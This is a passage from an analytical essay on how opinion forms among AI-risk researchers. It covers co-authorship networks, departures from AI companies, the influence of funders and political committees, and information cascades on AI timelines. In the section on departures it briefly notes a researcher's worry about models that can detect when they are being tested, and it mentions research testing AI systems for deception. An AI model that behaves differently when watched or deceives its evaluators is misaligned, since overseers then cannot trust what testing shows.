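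A high figure could arise by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomized network, called null models. For the first, they kept every tie and reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, which shows how often collaborators would share a label if labels had nothing to do with collaboration. For the second, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who worked with whom, in case a few very prolific authors had produced the pattern. They made 1,000 networks of each kind, and fewer than 1% were as divided as the real one.

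Neither comparison corrects for the fact that co-authors share the keywords used to label them. Shuffling the labels destroys this built-in match, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if authors had chosen their co-authors at random.

Labelling authors by keywords also hides people who work in both fields. An author with only safety papers cannot have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count for both of them. Every tie between the fields must therefore involve someone whose papers contain keywords from both lists. More than half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) fit this description, and the 83.1% figure makes sense only if the calculation assigned each of them to a single field.

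Even perfect labels would describe topics rather than beliefs. "Jailbreaking" and "explainability" are safety keywords, while "copyright" and "data privacy" are ethics keywords, and readers can't tell from any of them whether an author expects a catastrophe. People who study the same subject work together because they need the same skills and data. Heart surgeons mostly write papers with other heart surgeons, but that isn't evidence that they disagree with dermatologists about medicine. To test for sorting on belief, researchers would have to ask authors what they think, then check whether people who study the same topic prefer collaborators who agree with them.

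Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, which suggests that a handful of people connect the two. Their detailed results count authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators that link a safety author to an ethics author. With shuffled labels, the figure is 86.4%. Almost all of this concentration therefore arises because some researchers have far more collaborators than others, rather than from the divide between the fields.

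The evidence from distances in the network is also mixed. Chains of up to five steps link 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is a real gap. But such chains link only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be linked this way to a given safety author than to a given ethics colleague. Safety authors are better connected to each other, at 23.6%. The ethics authors look more like scattered specialists than a closed group.

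### Departures from OpenAI, Epoch and Anthropic

Attrition is the easiest stage to observe, because people who leave sometimes explain why. In 2024 OpenAI lost a large part of its long-term safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April, estimated that a group of about 30 people working on AGI safety had shrunk to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's work on controlling superintelligent AI, said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage left in October, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he had led and moving its members to other teams.

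Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic. Moves like theirs can widen the difference between two companies without anyone changing their mind, because the average level of worry among employees falls at the company a worried employee leaves and may rise at the one he joins. Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated and described people as "individually giving up", which is consistent with attrition.

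In Schneider's model, the person who leaves is usually one who turns out not to fit, but Kokotajlo thought the company had moved away from him. He told Goldman that its opposition to a Californian AI safety bill was in some sense a betrayal of the plan that he and others had in 2022. He also suspected that the majority and the company's incentives influenced those who stayed, by shaping which views counted as reasonable there. If so, attrition strengthens influence, because each doubter who leaves puts the rest in a smaller minority.

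The numbers come from a critic who had already resigned and could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some of his friends stayed at OpenAI to work on AGI safety, and others moved to teams where they could do similar research. OpenAI was also hiring quickly, so safety staff would have become a smaller share of the company even if none had left. The departures are good evidence that worried people left, but not of how much of the change in OpenAI's culture was due to attrition.

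In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett moved in the opposite direction. They left Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work throughout the economy. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X that he was "a traitor", which implies that he had once been on her side. People who had followed the founders' work disputed this, because the three had openly doubted the standard arguments for AI risk for some time. On that account, they had worked alongside a community whose main beliefs they never shared, and they did not convert to accelerationism when they left.

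Epoch's director, who stayed, said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more about it. His is a clearer case of a changed mind than the founders'. Someone who counted only departures would therefore miss him and mistake the founders for converts. Elmore's reaction also suggests that people who switch camps risk being called traitors. If people expect that, some will keep their doubts private, and their community will look more united than it is.

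Coxon's four months at Anthropic are an example of both attraction and attrition. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic's reputation for safety was part of what drew him there, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. He was also troubled by models that can detect when people are testing them.

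The day after Coxon announced his resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that the danger was real. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. But he did not see the danger as a reason to leave, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. If many people leave because they think, as Coxon did, that the danger makes it wrong to work there, the average p(doom) inside the company may hardly change. The staff will still become more alike, because fewer of them will hold that view.

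## The view that funding decides who joins and who stays

Most people can study AI risk full time only if somebody pays them. The same is true of people who build AI and of most people who argue in public that it should move faster. If funders share a set of views, they can make those views more common in a community by choosing whom to support, even if they persuade no one.

Funders could decide who joins and who stays in four ways. They can pay for entry through fellowships, courses and career advice. They can keep some organisations open and let others close. They can make dissent financially risky for people who depend on their money, and they can pay to give speakers they like a larger audience.

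Paying people to enter the field and choosing which organisations to fund are mainly forms of sorting. Fear of losing a grant or a salary is a form of social reinforcement, though a researcher who hides her doubts to keep a grant hasn't changed her mind. Paying for an audience can be persuasion or social reinforcement, depending on whether the speakers offer good arguments or mostly repeat themselves. A fellowship can both sort people, by paying the rent of a student who was already worried about AI, and persuade them, if its teachers convince a student who wasn't.

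Funders' choices add to the selection that happens through hiring and departure, so nearly everyone in the profession can be worried about AI risk even if the pool of qualified people is evenly divided.

### Ahmed's study of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, examines recruitment and money in the field. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting profits from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX into AI safety. She had known the community for years as a tight cluster on the edge of academic events, and wanted to see how sudden funding would change it. The group started with Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she said in Overthink's *AI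 Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*.

A seminar page from Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed worked at the time, lists the four practices the study analyses: online community-building (career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A computer science student could meet all four within a year. A career adviser suggests AI safety, a forecast convinces her that little time is left, she posts her first paper on a forum, and she enters a contest that pays for work on a problem the organisers chose. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the practices reinforce one another and keep the community going.

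The study did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after exposure to these practices, so it cannot show how much of the community's agreement the practices caused. It also did not examine a second community in the same depth. AI ethics has conferences, funders and favourite journals too, and without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusual or just a young academic field with a lot of money.

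Some of Ahmed's observations suggest that funding can change what people work on without changing what they believe. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching, and saw it as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideological project behind it. She also said that forum users had advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If she is right, an outsider could mistake a professor's research topic for a sign of belief.

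Other observations make it harder to argue that funding alone explains alarm about AI. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest", and that those who wanted to stop AI development altogether were not particularly well funded. If funders were rewarding alarm, that group should have received the most money.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 accidentally tested this view, because the Future Fund closed. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their work would still matter if the whole community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 the community was "bigger than ever". It therefore did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money, although it still had other donors, and ChatGPT, released the same month FTX collapsed, drew attention to AI risk.

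People who fund AI safety largely agree with Ahmed about what recruitment can achieve. They disagree about whether it is a problem.

### Fellowships, courses and career advice

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the field's main philanthropic funder, has a team whose job is to bring more talented people into the field. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include 80,000 Hours, university groups and several training programmes. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya, a member of the team, makes a "multiplier" argument that a person who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI risk for life has almost doubled the impact of their own career. The argument depends on how easily people change careers, and Asya offers evidence that they do so quite easily.

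In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers most. Respondents wrote down four influences without prompting, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Yudkowsky's writing came up in 11% of responses.

Asya cautions that the team found some respondents through the recruitment organisations themselves, that people may have thought of the team's grantees because the team was asking the questions, and that the answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. The survey also left out people who attended the same student groups but went into other careers, such as banking.

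Even a perfect survey of career influences would not show what changed people's beliefs. Asya also collected accounts from people whose work she admires. She chose the people herself, but their accounts show how differently the same funding can work. Max Nadeau, now at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that it was important for this to go well, before he knew that anyone worked on the problem. Meeting the community at Harvard gave him colleagues and a career, which is sorting. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, made friends in Oxford's effective altruism group who cared about AI safety and became interested in it by arguing with them, which sounds like persuasion.

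Marius Hobbhahn's case is the clearest example of a grant turning someone who was already convinced into a professional whose views count in the field. Someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He spent years studying so that he could work on the problem, but still worried about whether doing so was financially responsible. A grant in 2022 meant there was "no excuse anymore", and he went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

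MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, pairs researchers with mentors from AI companies and non-profits. Its winter 2027 programme offers a $19,200 stipend over 12 weeks, free housing and food, and at least $24,000 of computing power. MATS had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and it reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

That figure can't separate sorting from influence either. MATS tests applicants' reasoning, and mentors rank the ones they want, so its fellows are capable people who wanted to work on AI safety enough to spend hours applying. Many would have found a job in the field anyway. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so MATS can be very selective. Its published process includes no question about how likely applicants think a catastrophe is, though mentors may prefer applicants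 who share their research agenda.

Selection on belief is more explicit for recruiters. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, largely because of active recruitment. It calls "dedication to the cause" critical for recruiters, because committed people find it easier to inspire others. So newcomers will mostly meet the field through its most convinced members.

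### Which organisations survive

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

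A funder this large affects which organisations exist as well as which ones grow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, describes how the funder identifies a gap in the field, recruits a founder and helps start a project to fill it. Staff moved towards this approach as they came to expect powerful AI sooner. An organisation created this way will probably share the funder's assumptions about what is urgent, even if nobody on its staff changes their mind.

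Few people make these choices. The same post estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. In one case, $10 million for an institute was approved 12 days after a first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. This speed is useful if the danger is close, but it also means one person's judgement about which research matters can determine the careers of dozens of people.

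Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field depend on donors who already fear the risks of advanced AI. A sceptical non-profit that wanted to study the same questions would have to find money elsewhere. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that most AI research is practical and useful but lacks the money, attention and coherence of the movements behind AI safety. On his account, there may be more critics than there appear to be, because nobody funds them to form a single community.

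Funding can also steer research within the field. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has attracted many young researchers. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the trend "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. A student who takes up interpretability for reasons like these might never form an opinion about extinction, but a survey of safety researchers would still include her.

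Applicants may also learn to sound like the funder. A lawyer who replied to a Transformer article complained that organisations shape their "theories of impact", their accounts of how their work will help, to suit funders who want a certain number of people to switch to AI safety. This is one reader's experience, but if it is common, grant applications would be a poor guide to what applicants believe.

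### Salaries, shares and dissent

If people lose out by dissenting, we would expect a funded community to punish those who disagree, or at least make them afraid. Some members of the safety community have called for more caution in hiring. After three people, evidently the founders of Mechanize, left one forecasting organisation for a startup, casebash urged such organisations in *casebash's Shortform* to be more careful about hiring. casebash also saw value in employing people with different views, and objected to people less worried about AI risk using what they had learned to profit from the AI boom. But a cautious manager can't know in advance which sceptic will start a company, and may find it easier to hire no sceptics.

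Coefficient Giving's treatment of Epoch AI, the organisation the Mechanize founders left, is evidence against this view. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended renewing Epoch's funding with $68 million over three years, more than double what they had given it in the previous four, even though Epoch's director was growing more sceptical. A funder that punished doubt would probably not have done that. But Epoch's data on AI progress are useful to people on every side, and a grantee with less to offer might be more likely to lose its funding.

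People also criticise Coefficient Giving on the forums its grantees use. In the replies to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one commenter wrote that the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and worried that the funder was monopolising talent. Another pointed out that the recent graduates it cited as successful hires had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. But these comments don't include the views of anyone unwilling to criticise the funder publicly. A Coefficient Giving staff member acknowledged in the thread that money from other sources is scarcer, so an organisation that fell out with it would have few alternatives.

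AI companies can pay much more than grants do. The average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Ahmed mentioned in passing to Overthink that someone might earn $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic. At that salary, 1,000 researchers would cost $400 million a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Frontier companies give much of their pay as shares, which employees receive in stages. An employee who thinks the industry should stop will therefore lose money by leaving early, and would lose more if the industry did stop.

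This gives employees a motive to believe that their company's work is justified. It doesn't give them a motive to think AI is harmless, because a company that sells itself as the careful developer of a dangerous technology can benefit from its employees' worries. Career interest may therefore be a better explanation of why Anthropic staff accept the argument for racing than of how dangerous they think AI is.

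In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The agreements could have kept former employees quiet without changing their opinions, leading outsiders to think they were happier with OpenAI than they were.

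Money can also make it easier for dissenters to leave AI companies. Coefficient Giving now helps its grantees pay higher salaries so that they can compete for staff, and it is looking for founders, especially among employees of frontier companies. A worried engineer who couldn't afford to resign in 2022 may have an offer in 2026. In that case, philanthropy increases attrition at the companies and raises the average level of worry among non-profit staff.

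### Accelerationist writing and political committees

Accelerationists accuse people in the safety community of raising alarm because they are paid to. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers", and put people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm in the second group. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and published the essay on its website, so by his own test his optimism deserves the same suspicion.

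Guillaume Verdon, who helped start effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, also raised $14.1 million in venture capital for his computer chip company, Extropic, in 2023. That was more than a year after he began posting, so the investment can't have caused his original views. The investors were funding chip development rather than his writing, though a founder with a large following is more likely to be heard than an anonymous account.

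Since 2025, both sides of the argument over regulation have raised money for super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants faster deployment and one set of national rules, launched in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. On the other side, Anthropic backs Public First, a network that supports stronger safeguards.

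CNBC added up what the groups had reported spending on congressional candidates by 20 October 2026. UA.News relayed the figures in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| Reported spending | Leading the Future network | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General elections | about $8 million | $6.9 million |

The side that wants more regulation spent slightly more, which doesn't fit the idea that worried amateurs are facing a rich industry. Both sides got part of their money from people or companies that profit from AI.

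The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. A Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million to support him. He lost the primary by 39% to 35%. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

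Committees like these sort politicians by supporting candidates who already agree with them. They may also influence politicians they don't fund. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety (quoted from WIRED in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). A legislator who has seen millions of dollars spent to defeat Bores might drop a bill without changing her opinion of it.

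The money bought less in November. Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*), and most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Many things besides AI affect elections, and it was a bad year for Republicans, so the results are weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked. But voters hadn't all adopted the industry's view. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not.

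### Whether money follows belief

A defender of the safety community can reply that the beliefs came first and led to the funding. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, fifteen years after Yudkowsky founded MIRI. Open Philanthropy's donors and staff heard the arguments, found them convincing and paid for more work on them. Andreessen can say much the same about investors who believed in AI before they put money into it. On this view, it is no stranger for worried donors to pay worried researchers than for a cancer charity to pay people who think cancer is important.

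This reply explains the origin of the funding better than its later effects. Early believers can attract donors, whose money then draws in later believers. The effect of funding also depends on how donors react to people who disagree with them.

Open Philanthropy has funded disagreement about AI risk. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for an essay rejecting the argument that human evolution gives reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outrun its good behaviour. Open Philanthropy also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought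 sceptics and worried experts together in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. In a smaller example, Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety criticised a network that includes the publication's main funder.

The contest shows that a sceptic could win money from a funder worried about AI risk. It is weaker evidence that a sceptic could build a career on such funding, because a $50,000 prize is a one-off payment, whereas Coefficient Giving now makes grants of tens of millions of dollars. The winning essays also stayed close to questions the funder had chosen. Someone who thought the whole subject was a distraction from present harms would have had trouble entering.

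Funding has not produced complete agreement among experts either. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* found more disagreement than expected among 17 safety experts. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that receives Coefficient Giving money for its events, published the work. But all 17 experts took the risk seriously, so their disagreements could be about details that a funder would tolerate.

A direct test would measure whether people's beliefs change after they receive money. Researchers could ask applicants for their views before a funding decision and again two years later, then compare those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start out much alike, so if the winners became more worried than the losers, the grant or the job it paid for would be the likely cause. If both groups kept their original views, funding would be sorting people.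 Neither Coefficient Giving's survey nor MATS's alumni figures can test this, because they record careers and not beliefs. MATS already ranks its applicants, so it could run this test on its next intake, and an AI company could do the same with the candidates it almost hired.

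## The view that deference and information cascades narrow opinion

Deference changes people's beliefs, whereas hiring and funding can make the members of a community alike without changing anyone's beliefs. If enough people adopt a respected colleague's estimate, a community of hundreds can hold a view that only two or three of them worked out.

Two economics papers published in 1992 independently showed that sensible people who only want the right answer can all end up copying a wrong one.

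### How copying becomes rational

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Banerjee described 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes into A.

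The second person sees this and realises that the first person's hint favoured A. That hint cancels out her own, so she chooses A for its slight initial advantage. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and he chooses A too. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

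If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. By joining the herd, she withheld useful evidence from the people who chose after her. Banerjee called this harm a "herd externality". He showed that people might agree in advance to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "information cascade". In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person has private evidence about whether adopting it is worthwhile, and can see earlier people's choices but not their evidence. A cascade starts when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have, so she and everyone after her copy those choices.

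To see how often this goes wrong, suppose people announce in turn whether they think AGI will arrive before 2040. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each person's private evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. If the earlier announcements and a person's own evidence balance exactly, she follows her own evidence.

The first two people therefore both announce what their evidence suggests. If both say yes, the third person knows of two pieces of evidence for yes. Even if her own evidence points to no, yes is ahead by two to one, so she says yes. The fourth person knows that the third would have said yes either way, so he learns nothing from her answer and also says yes, whatever his own evidence suggests. If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person is in the same position as the first. So a cascade starts once one answer leads by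 two.

Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The rest of the time they disagree and the next pair starts again. A cascade has to begin with a pair that agrees, so the probability that it is wrong is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

If 25 people wrote down their answers privately instead, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Their evidence is equally good in both cases, but copying hides most of it. Copying also starts quickly, with only about a 1% chance that ten people announce their answers without a cascade.

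The share of cascades that are wrong depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that people toss a coin in that case. A second person's yes is then weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss. Under this assumption, about 25% of cascades are wrong.

An observer who understands how a cascade forms will treat a thousand people saying yes as no stronger evidence than the first two. If people follow their own evidence in a tie, the first two answers put the odds that yes is correct at (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to one, and later answers in the cascade don't raise them. This makes cascades fragile. If one person in a yes cascade publishes her evidence for no, the lead for yes falls from two pieces of evidence to one, and the next person whose own evidence points to no will say no. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted this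 with conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters, which tends to be hard to dislodge.

The model can also explain why communities disagree with each other. Two separate groups with equally good evidence of this kind will settle on opposite answers about 26% of the time, depending on who happened to speak first.

### Tests in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by asking people to guess in turn. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used two urns with different mixtures of balls. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of the urns, publicly predicted which urn it came from, and earned money if correct. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could rationally form.

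However, participants copied less reliably than the theory predicts. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that when a participant's own draw contradicted the cascade, they went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and Holt's rounds had only six predictions each, so Goeree and colleagues ran longer ones, with 20 or 40. In theory, every one of these longer rounds should have produced a cascade that lasted to the end, but only 25 of 322 did.

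When participants broke a cascade, their own signal contradicted it 84% of the time, so later participants could learn from the break. New cascades then formed, and when the group switched answers, it moved from the wrong one to the right one more often than the reverse.

Participants may even copy too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this type. When following others against their own signal was the best choice, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have by guessing. On average, they abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although any odds above even would have justified doing so. Other economists have since argued that the paper's method of estimating payoffs can make rational players look irrational.

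These experiments make a permanent, unanimous cascade about AI seem unlikely. They are less informative about deference to experts, because participants had no reason to think the person before them knew more than they did. On a forum where some members have spent years studying a question, people may copy others much more readily.

### Whom forum users followed on AI timelines

Deference is a particular concern for AI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI or something similar will arrive. Sam Clarke suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had worked one out themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), he worried that people were treating one another's views as independent when those views might all trace back to about ten people.

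In October 2022, Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the effective altruism forum to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers among the 91 respondents were the respondents themselves, meaning their independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer.

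Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, came next. Respondents named each of them at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, as Clarke also did, changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Cotra owed her position largely to a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors". It used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing power. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the report gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and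 a median arrival date of about 2050, meaning that it was as likely to arrive before that year as after it.

Several popular answers depended on the same assumptions or arguments, so Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report in one cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. He gave Kokotajlo a cluster of his own, but that separation is doubtful. One forum user remembers a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on Cotra's shoulders. If so, he built on her work but reached a much earlier date than she did.

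The high number of people who named themselves may be misleading. A commenter suggested that people avoid admitting, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own, and that the results might really show whom people claim to defer to. Another user thought they had probably claimed an inside view on the form, but looking back felt they mostly had confusion, distrust of other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from spending time with a particular group. Respondents to Clarke's survey also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns someone else's argument into an independent impression.

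The survey may have missed some deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones, so a respondent who named an obscure forecaster might have been following Cotra indirectly. But the answers varied more than he had expected. Respondents chose to take part, so the results may not represent forum users, let alone everyone who worries about AI.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It took place the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated it. By then Cotra had already brought her median forward to about 2040. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credits it with foreseeing the AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It says current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

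Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. She thinks they understand the conceptual arguments as well as she does and have much more practical experience with the best models. Anyone who still defers to Cotra on timelines is therefore partly deferring to them.

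The move to earlier dates shows that deference did not stop opinion from changing. The move is consistent with a cascade, because cascades are expected to break when new evidence arrives, but timelines would also have moved if most people had watched AI improve and changed their estimates independently.

### Counting one report three times

Deference also makes people overconfident if they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a report contains evidence that makes AGI by 2040 twice as likely as not, and three people each read it and adopt its odds of two to one. A newcomer who starts at even odds asks all three. If he treats them as independent sources, he multiplies their odds:

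2 × 2 × 2 = 8

He now thinks AGI by 2040 is eight times as likely as not, a probability of 89%. The report supports only 67%.

The error grows if the three people also consult one another. Each of them can make the newcomer's mistake and move to odds of eight to one. A second newcomer who multiplies their new odds gets 512 to one, or a probability of 99.8%, even though the only evidence is still a single report. People rarely multiply odds explicitly, but they do become more confident when several people they respect agree.

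Someone who replied to Clarke's 2022 post remembered tracing a belief to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach some milestone. Almost none of them could explain why, except that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people, and the claim went back to Demis Hassabis. The dozen or more people were all repeating one forecast from someone well placed to make it, and AI reached the milestone about a year later. This is only an anecdote, and the commenter had forgotten what the milestone was.

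As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people say where their estimates come from. A person might say that she defers to Cotra because Cotra has thought about the question most, or that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model. A listener who hears three such answers can see that they all draw on Cotra. People who keep their independent impression separate from their final estimate can also report both.

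Deference could lead people to share a whole set of beliefs, as well as to agree on a single question. If Yudkowsky's readers copy his views on timelines, control and policy, those views will occur together among his readers because he holds all of them. The effect depends on people following the same person across several subjects. Someone who takes timelines from Cotra but policy views from an economist would weaken the pattern.

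### Deference among sceptics and accelerationists

No survey comparable to Clarke's seems to have asked sceptics whom they defer to. Yann LeCun is an obvious candidate, but a sceptic who cites him may have checked his reasoning or may already have agreed with him.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all won the Turing Award, so scientific reputation alone would not lead anyone to follow LeCun over the other two, or to cite only Hinton. People who do either must be using some other test, such as job experience, the quality of the arguments, or whether the expert already agrees with them.

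The cascade model arguably fits the old academic attitude to AI risk better than it fits the forums. Before 2023, a doctoral student could see that hardly any senior researchers in her department worked on extinction risk, but she couldn't tell which of them had studied the arguments and rejected them and which had never looked. If she assumed that they had good reasons and chose another topic, the next student would see one more person avoiding the subject. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used a similar example from academic publishing, in which a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper becomes more inclined to reject it.

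AI risk became a respectable topic soon after Hinton and Bengio spoke out, as one would expect if their statements had broken a cascade. But ChatGPT had just given every academic new evidence about AI, which could also explain the change. The example of famous scientists may also have made it less embarrassing to take extinction seriously, in which case social reinforcement had kept researchers away from the subject.

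Investors who share accelerationist views can see where others put their money more easily than they can see why. An investor who knows little about AI may reasonably treat a well-known firm's large bet as a sign that the firm knows something. If that investor copies the bet, a third may count the two bets as separate judgements. Banerjee suggested that investors, and academics who pick fashionable research topics, might behave like his diners. Such copying could spread optimism about AI's abilities or profits, but an investor can copy a bet without accepting the political case for building AI as fast as possible.

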